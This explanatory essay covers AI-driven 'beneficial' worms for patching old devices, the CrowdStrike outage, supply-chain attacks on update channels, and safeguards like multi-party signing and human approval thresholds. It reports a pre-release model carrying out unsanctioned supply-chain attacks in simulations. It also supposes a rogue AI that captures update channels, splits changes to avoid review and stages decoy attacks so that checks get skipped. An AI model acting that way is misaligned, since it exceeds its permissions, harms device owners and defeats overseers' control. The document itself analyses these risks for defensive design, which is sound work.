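Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thinks somebody should protect abandoned devices by breaking into them before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic described how its model Claude Mythos Preview had written a browser attack that combined four flaws to escape two layers of protection. The next day, Madhavapeddy was worried about the hundreds of millions of embedded devices that nobody can easily upgrade. His *The Internet needs an antibotty immune system, stat* (2026) argues that the only practical short-term defence is for the most capable AI models to write "beneficial attacks" that inoculate old devices remotely. Such models can work from a device's compiled program, so they wouldn't need its maker's source code.

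"Antibotty" combines "antibody" and "botnet". *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (Madhavapeddy, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) had already sketched how it would work. Each computer checks the devices near it, such as those on a friend's home wifi. If it finds one with malware or a known flaw, it either cuts the device off or uses the flaw to get in and install a fix. Neighbouring machines can filter the device's traffic in the meantime. If no fix exists, they refuse to connect to it.

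Staying local makes the search faster. A typical home network has 254 usable addresses. At 200 attempts per second, the rate Weaver and Ellis assumed for their simulated worm, a neighbouring machine could check them all in under two seconds. At the same rate, one outside machine would need about eight months to try all 4.3 billion internet addresses. However, the neighbouring machine must already have information about the flaw, and a worm that gets into one machine on the network can search the rest just as quickly.

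Madhavapeddy and colleagues called this a thought experiment and gave reasons for caution. One computer can't easily tell a pacemaker from a light bulb in a hallway, so they wanted a hierarchy of controllers to coordinate the others. They also noted that any attacker who has joined the network can learn from an alert about a flaw how to exploit it.

In an update to his post, Madhavapeddy relays a story from Justin Cormack, another software engineer. Cormack knew someone who maintained a widely used program, and millions of devices still ran old versions with a vulnerability. The maintainer wanted to fix them and was able to, but a lawyer advised that it would be illegal. The story is second-hand and doesn't include the lawyer's reasoning, but the advice fits the usual rule that writing a program doesn't give someone permission to enter the machines that run it.

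### Welchia and the Marines

Something like this already went wrong in 2003 with Welchia, a worm that removed its rival Blaster. Blaster searched for new victims fairly slowly, but Welchia sent test messages so fast that it clogged local networks. Welchia, rather than Blaster, disrupted the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps, according to Weaver and Ellis.

A better programmer could have avoided that fault, but some of their other objections are harder to answer. Someone who writes a white worm can't be sure where it will go. Even if the worm is restricted to the private addresses one company uses, thousands of other networks use the same range, so if an employee takes an infected laptop to a hospital, the worm may spread to the hospital's machines. Even a correct patch may require a restart, and restarting a critical machine can do more harm than an infection that leaves it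 running. The worm's author also has to decide when to release it. The best detection systems of 2006 still gave about one false alarm a day, and each could have set off a worm for no reason.

Releasing a white worm is also a crime whatever the motive, and permission from the American government wouldn't make it legal in Brazil. Weaver and Ellis warn that a country might treat a damaging white worm from a foreign state as an act of war.

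They add that anyone with legitimate access to a machine can use an ordinary update system, so only someone without permission needs a white worm. This is a good argument against releasing one among office PCs, but it is weaker for an abandoned camera, which has no update system.

In *Benevolent Worms*, a 2008 post on Schneier on Security, Schneier objects to the lack of consent. He writes that good software distribution lets people choose what they install, adapts to each machine, is easy to stop or undo, and leaves a clear record. A worm spreads best without these features. An AI could meet some of these conditions by, for instance, testing its attack on a copy of the camera's software and keeping a public list of the devices it changed. But if it also waited for each owner's agreement, it would lose the speed that makes this approach attractive.

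One reader of the post replied that nobody may start a fire on their own land and keep the fire brigade out. On this view, an unpatched server is a public nuisance, and patching it by force is milder than suing its owner or cutting off its connection. The comparison fits an infected machine better than a merely vulnerable one. Unlike a fire brigade, a stranger's AI also has no legal authority and cannot directly see the danger.

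Two anonymous efforts show what inoculation has meant in practice. Starting in 2016, a worm called Hajime spread through cameras and routers, closed some of the network ports that the Mirai botnet used, and displayed a message claiming to come from a "white hat". Hajime ran only in memory, so its changes disappeared whenever a device restarted. The following year, BrickerBot's author went further and destroyed vulnerable devices, claiming to have ruined more than ten million. Nobody has confirmed that number, and the owners had to buy replacements.

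Much of Madhavapeddy's idea would still work if the AI needed the owner's permission. A household owns most of the devices on its network, so it could authorise an AI on its router to repair its old camera by exploiting the camera's own flaw. That permission would not cover guests' phones. Schneier on Security points out that software licences would have to change before owners could patch products themselves, and that this raises questions of compatibility and liability.

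### Scanning, quarantine and replacement

A 2018 change to Japanese law lets a national research institute try common passwords on devices across the Japanese internet without the owners' permission, which would otherwise be a crime. The programme, called NOTICE, began in February 2019. By that June it had covered about 90 million addresses and logged in to 147 devices. The institute may not repair the devices. It passes their addresses to the internet providers, which contact the customers.

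The small number is partly reassuring, but the first scans tried only about a hundred combinations of names and passwords and couldn't detect devices behind a router. Contacting customers may not achieve much. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Cetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a Dutch internet provider and found that customers who were emailed about an infected device did no better at removing the infection than those who received nothing.

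The same provider had far more success with quarantine. It put some infected customers in a "walled garden", where their browser showed only a page explaining the problem and how to fix it. Within 14 days, 92% had got rid of the infection. Between 58% and 74% of the customers who received no notice also lost it, probably because Mirai, like Hajime, disappears when a device restarts. Quarantine therefore accounts for only part of the 92%, and the experiment involved just a couple of hundred customers. The result is still good evidence that a provider can get a device cleaned without accessing it. Quarantine works less well for a device that has no fix, since the owner can only unplug it.

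A network provider or a company can also block attacks before they reach a vulnerable device. Schneier expects AI systems to do this for old software that nobody can reliably patch. Blocking attacks leaves the flaw in place, but it requires permission only from whoever runs the network.

Longer support periods will help later, but the five-year minimum in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply until December 2027, so it hasn't yet helped with the routers people already own. Even with five years of support, a router that works for ten years may go without patches for half that time.

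Governments could pay people to replace such devices, but this can be expensive. In the main American example, Congress first gave small telephone companies $1.9 billion to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese firms it considered a security risk. Approved claims came to almost $5 billion, and Congress didn't provide the rest until December 2024, more than four years after it created the scheme. Home routers are much cheaper, but a voucher works only if the owner knows the router is old and is willing to replace it.

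Some states have gone beyond notices and vouchers. American judges can approve the removal of malware from private machines. In May 2025 Japan passed a law on "active cyber defence" that lets the police and the armed forces enter and disable servers used in serious attacks, normally after an independent commission approves. The law will take full effect only by 2027, so it is too early to judge its results. It also deals with machines that are already part of an attack, so it would cover a router that a rogue AI has captured much better than the millions the AI might capture next.

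## What happens when the channel fails or is captured?

A vendor can do more damage to the machines its updates reach than most intruders could. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Falcon agent a content update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but hospitals and airlines depended on many of the computers that crashed.

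### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. Each rule for detecting these attacks compares an event with a list of conditions, one per field. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rules' definition listed 21 fields, but the agent's code supplied only 20 values.

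Nobody noticed the missing value for five months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the agent never checked that value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all used the wildcard, as did the first rules it sent to customers. On 19 July it released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. A checking program had examined both rules beforehand, but it passed them because it relied on the definition, which specified 21 values.

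The agent on customers' machines then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and accessed an invalid memory address. Because this part of Falcon ran in the kernel, the error crashed Windows itself.

CrowdStrike correctly stresses that such content is configuration data, not code, but a particular piece of data can trigger a previously harmless bug in a program. A defensive AI could therefore cause the same kind of crash by writing only detection rules, without changing the agent's code.

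CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which was too late for the machines that already had it. Falcon's driver loads early in startup to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs. A crashed PC therefore restarted, loaded the driver, read the bad file and crashed again, usually before it could download the correction. Somebody had to start each of these machines in a recovery mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they often needed its recovery key first.

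More than 97% of Falcon's Windows agents were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). These figures overstate the recovery because they include the machines that never crashed.

By the end of July, CrowdStrike had changed the agent to check that a value exists before reading it, and its build tools to reject a mismatch in the number of fields. Its tests now try a specific value in every field. CrowdStrike also introduced gradual rollouts after the outage. At each stage, it waits and checks for crashes, false alarms and slow machines before continuing the rollout or withdrawing the rule.

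### Counting the cost of a slow rollout

Each pause in a staged rollout gives an attacker time. Suppose a security company protects 10 million machines, a rogue AI has captured 1,000 of them through a flaw, and the company has a content update that blocks the attack. The company sends the update to 1% of the machines and waits four hours, expands to 10% and waits eight, then expands to half and waits twelve. The remaining machines get the update 24 hours after the rollout began.

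While 1% of the machines have protection, the attack spreads at about 99% of its full speed, and later at 90% and 50%. The rollout therefore gives the attacker as much growth as

*4 × 0.99 + 8 × 0.9 + 12 × 0.5 ≈ 17 hours*

at full speed. If the number of captured machines doubles every four hours, this is 4.3 doublings, and 1,000 machines become nearly 20,000.

Suppose the update is faulty and crashes every machine that installs it. With a staged rollout, the company notices after 100,000 machines crash, rather than crashing all 10 million. Staging is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault, multiplied by the 9.9 million machines staging would save, exceeds the number of extra machines captured because of staging. This calculation treats a crashed machine and a captured one as equally bad, which is roughly fair for an office PC but not for a laboratory server that holds many secrets.

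| Captured machines double every | Extra machines captured during the rollout | Staging is worthwhile if a fault is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | About 640 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 4 hours | About 18,600 | 1 in 530 |
| 1 hour | About 4.9 million | 1 in 2 |

The last row allows for the attack slowing down as it runs out of targets. Against an attack that fast, a 24-hour rollout makes sense only if the company expects half of its emergency updates to crash machines.

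It could instead shorten the stages. If it waits 15 minutes at 1% and 45 minutes at 10%, then releases the update to everyone, it loses only about 900 extra machines to the attack that doubles hourly. An hour would also have been long enough to catch the July 2024 fault, because Falcon crashed the next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, which happens constantly on a running PC. An hour would not be long enough to catch a fault that takes longer to appear, such as a rule that breaks a payroll program used once a month.

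Most attackers today are slow enough for the longer schedule to work. When researchers disclosed two flaws in a backup program on 4 October 2026, attackers began using them three days later, according to TechRadar's *Hackers turn business backup servers into crypto mines*. But the margin is shrinking. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to take control of a simulated company network with strong defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). No staff were responding to the attack, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a misconfigured router gave the model a better start than AISI had intended. The figure is also the time to take control of one network, not the time for the number of compromised networks to double. Still, a model that fast could finish before a 24-hour rollout did.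 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

### When the update itself is the attack

Delaying updates can also protect against malicious ones, which can arrive through the same channel as faulty ones. In CNews' *Серверы антивируса eScan взломали, скомпрометировали и раздавали с них вредонос* (2026), Dmitry Gvozdev, the head of a Russian technology company, said the only defence he could think of was to put off updates that aren't critical, since news of a hacked vendor usually spreads quickly.

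That would not have helped the customers of SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion program monitors computer networks. In early 2020, hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence inserted a back door into Orion while SolarWinds was building it, and nobody found it until December. Of roughly 33,000 Orion customers, fewer than 18,000 may have installed the bad version, according to a company filing reported by Krebs on Security (2020). The hackers then ignored nearly all of them. In WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, SolarWinds' chief executive estimates that the hackers compromised about 100 companies and a dozen government agencies.

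The attackers behind NotPetya wanted to destroy data rather than steal secrets. They got into M.E.Doc, an accounting program popular in Ukraine, and ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots’ cunning backdoor* (2017) found their back door in three M.E.Doc updates released between April and June 2017. On 27 June they used that access to release NotPetya, which demanded a ransom but left victims very unlikely to recover their files. NotPetya also spread by itself through company networks, so it reached many machines that had never run M.E.Doc. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, according to its chairman.

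In November 2026 an attacker captured the update storage of cPGuard, a security product for web-hosting servers. The attacker uploaded fake updates within five minutes, and over roughly the next 70 minutes, about 2,950 servers installed one and ran it with full privileges, according to Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026). The update was a short script that stole password hashes and login keys and left a backdoor. OPSShield, which makes cPGuard, doesn't yet know how the attacker got the upload key.

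| | SolarWinds, 2020 | M.E.Doc and NotPetya, 2017 | cPGuard, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attackers captured | The process that builds Orion | The accounting program's code and updates | The storage that holds updates |
| Machines or customers that received the bad update | Fewer than 18,000 customers | No reliable count | About 2,950 servers |
| Attacked afterwards | About 100 companies and a dozen agencies | Many more machines than M.E.Doc's own users had | All 2,950 lost data; OPSShield gives no number for later logins by hand |
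| Time before discovery | About nine months | About ten weeks, until NotPetya | Hours |

The SolarWinds hackers used well under 1% of the access they had gained. Whoever tampered with DAEMON Tools, a program for opening disk images, was just as selective. Kaspersky's *Popular DAEMON Tools software compromised* (2026) counted several thousand infection attempts but found that only a dozen machines received further malware. Human spies choose a few victims because each intrusion takes skilled work and increases the risk of discovery. A rogue AI would be much less short of skilled labour, so it might exploit every machine that took the update. The small number of victims in past cases is therefore poor evidence of how much damage an AI would do if it captured a channel.

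AI models may attempt supply-chain attacks without anyone asking them to. AISI found in September 2026 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

A rogue AI would value an update channel more than any single machine. OPSShield puts the time from the attacker's first probe to the fake update at about ten hours, or nearly five servers captured per minute of effort. The AI would also gain the vendor's head start over a worm. Antivirus software might even help the AI, since customers often set it to ignore trusted programs. Microsoft is presumably far harder to break into than a maker of hosting software, but an AI could spend a thousand times the effort and still find the attack worthwhile.

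### Orders from a government

Someone can also capture a channel without breaking in. In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI wanted to read an iPhone that one of them had used for work, but the phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a version of the phone's operating system without that protection and sign it so that the phone would accept it. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders they need to do their work.

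Apple refused, arguing that no law let a court conscript its engineers to weaken its own product, and that other police forces would soon demand the same tool for other phones. The FBI answered that Apple could keep the software on its premises and make it work only on this one phone. In March the FBI got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case, so no appeals court decided whether it could compel Apple. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had meanwhile ruled for Apple in a drugs case, finding that the Act didn't authorize the order the government sought.

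The San Bernardino phone belonged to the gunman's employer, the county government, which had agreed to the search. But Apple objected because of the risk to everyone else, whose phones would accept the same signature if Apple ever signed such software for them. A government facing a rogue AI would have a much stronger reason to demand a signed update than one investigating a single crime, and it might not want to give up that power afterwards.

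Governments can also order updates for everybody. On 21 November 2025, India told phone makers to install a state anti-fraud app on new phones and to add it through an update to phones already in the supply chain, according to SANS. The app could report fraudulent calls and block stolen phones, which are reasonable aims, but critics feared it would be used for surveillance. The government withdrew the order within two weeks. The United States banned Kaspersky partly because it similarly feared that Moscow could order the company to misuse its access to customers' machines.

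### Relying on one company's AI

The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that relying on AI for defence could give the leading AI company unprecedented power. AI can find so many flaws that software makers need AI to fix them in time, and the police and the army may come to need it for similar reasons. At present the top companies' models are a few months apart and fairly interchangeable. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability. People might then have to rely on the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI. If its developers had trained it to obey their chief executive, they could have something close to a private army inside the state.

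This worry depends heavily on how fast AI improves and how far ahead one company gets. Update channels offer some protection because the company that develops an AI doesn't have to be the one that holds the signing key. Microsoft, for example, could reject a suspicious fix from one developer's model or use another developer's model to examine it.

But the separation offers little protection if Microsoft can't understand what it signs. Suppose only one model can find the flaws that a rogue AI is using, and it proposes a thousand repairs a month that no engineer or rival model can fully check. Microsoft would keep the key but sign what it received, since refusing would leave a billion PCs exposed. The AI's developer would then control the channel in practice without having captured it. Keeping several companies at the same level of AI capability would help, but according to the blog, a closer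 race leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe.

### What each safeguard would stop

Some vendors' updaters still lack ordinary signature checks. In August 2026 attackers diverted internet traffic meant for the maker of Virtualizor, a program that manages virtual servers, and supplied their own update. Virtualizor's updater did not check signatures, and one hosting company found five of the 34 servers it examined compromised, according to Хакер's *BGP-атака позволила распространить вредоносные обновления Virtualizor* (2026). Attackers exploited a similar weakness in the text editor Notepad++, which lasted until late 2025, according to Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates* (2026). Signature checks would have stopped both attacks. They did not protect SolarWinds' customers, because the company had signed the malicious updates itself, as Krebs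 on Security (2020) reported.

**Requiring several parties to sign** each update protects against a stolen key or one corrupt insider. A vendor could split its key among five holders, any three of whom can sign together. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker controls at least three is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. The holders must be independent for this to work. Five employees who approve whatever the build server produces would all have signed the SolarWinds update. Giving one or two shares to an outside auditor would make it harder for the vendor, its AI or a government to act alone. Updates would take longer to release, since three people have to be available and review what they sign.

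**Public logs** protect against secret updates. The vendor publishes a hash of every update in a list that it can only add to, and machines refuse any update that isn't listed. Adding an entry takes seconds. From April to July 2026, attackers altered files on the servers of AOMEI, which makes backup software, for five to ten minutes at a time and then restored the originals. They supplied a matching checksum, so the malware passed the program's own test. AOMEI's initial review found no evidence of a breach, according to Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* (2026). With a log, the attackers would have had to leave a permanent entry that AOMEI had not written. A government could still compel a vendor to send a special update to one person's phone, but the entry would reveal that the update existed.

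**Reproducible builds** let outsiders check that an update matches its source code. Engineers set up the build so that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file, and independent parties compare their results. This would probably have exposed the back door in Orion, because it was not in SolarWinds' source code. In October 2026 a hacker replaced released versions of a tool made by the cloud company OVHcloud without changing the source. People who built the tool themselves were safe, according to Help Net Security's *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* (2026). Rebuilding doesn't help if the malicious code is in the source, whether a hacker or the vendor's own AI put it there. For Windows, Microsoft would also have to show its secret code to whoever rebuilds it, and compiling all of it takes hours.

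**Independent rollback** limits the damage after other safeguards fail. A small recovery program, separate from the software it protects, keeps the last working version and restores it if the machine repeatedly fails to start. With such a program, most of the 8.5 million machines could have repaired themselves. The program needs to be separate because an attacker may block the vendor's repair. In January 2026, a malicious update to the antivirus program eScan cut infected PCs off from eScan's servers, and customers had to contact the company for a fix (The Hacker News, *eScan Antivirus Update Servers Compromised to Deliver Multi-Stage Malware*, 2026). Like Microsoft's Known Issue Rollback, the recovery program must not undo security fixes.

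**Limits on what a content update may do** keep small mistakes from doing much damage. For example, the agent could accept rules that block a connection or quarantine a file, but never rules that run new commands or erase a disk. It should skip a rule it can't read instead of crashing. An attacker who captured the content channel could still quarantine harmless files, but couldn't take over the machines. These limits slow the response only when an emergency calls for an action nobody foresaw, because the vendor then has to send a full update.

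**Requiring human approval for changes above a set scale** restrains the AI that operates the channel. The AI might be allowed to change up to 1,000 machines on its own, but need one engineer's approval for up to 100,000 and two engineers' approval for more. The vendor should count related changes together, or the AI could avoid review by splitting a large change into many small ones. Approval takes minutes at best, which is far too slow against a worm like Slammer. It also becomes a formality if the engineers receive more requests than they can understand.

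| Safeguard | Would it have prevented or contained the July 2024 crash? | The SolarWinds back door? | A secret update ordered by a government? | Delay in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several signers | No | No | Only if enough signers refuse | Minutes to hours |
| Public log | No | No, the update was public | It would reveal that the update existed | Seconds |
| Reproducible build | No | Probably | Only if the checkers see the source and object | Hours for a large program |
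| Independent rollback | Yes | Only after discovery | No | None |
| Limits on content | Yes, if the agent skips bad rules | No, it came in a full update | Partly | None for foreseen actions |
| Human approval | Probably not | No | Only if the staff refuse | Minutes to hours |

A vendor can avoid some of the delay by having its signers and engineers review and approve a set of emergency actions in advance, such as closing a named service for 24 hours. The AI could then use those actions immediately, but anything permanent or unfamiliar would still go through every check. The quick route needs strict limits because a rogue AI could stage a conspicuous attack on a few thousand machines to frighten the vendor into skipping the checks on an update that the AI had already poisoned.
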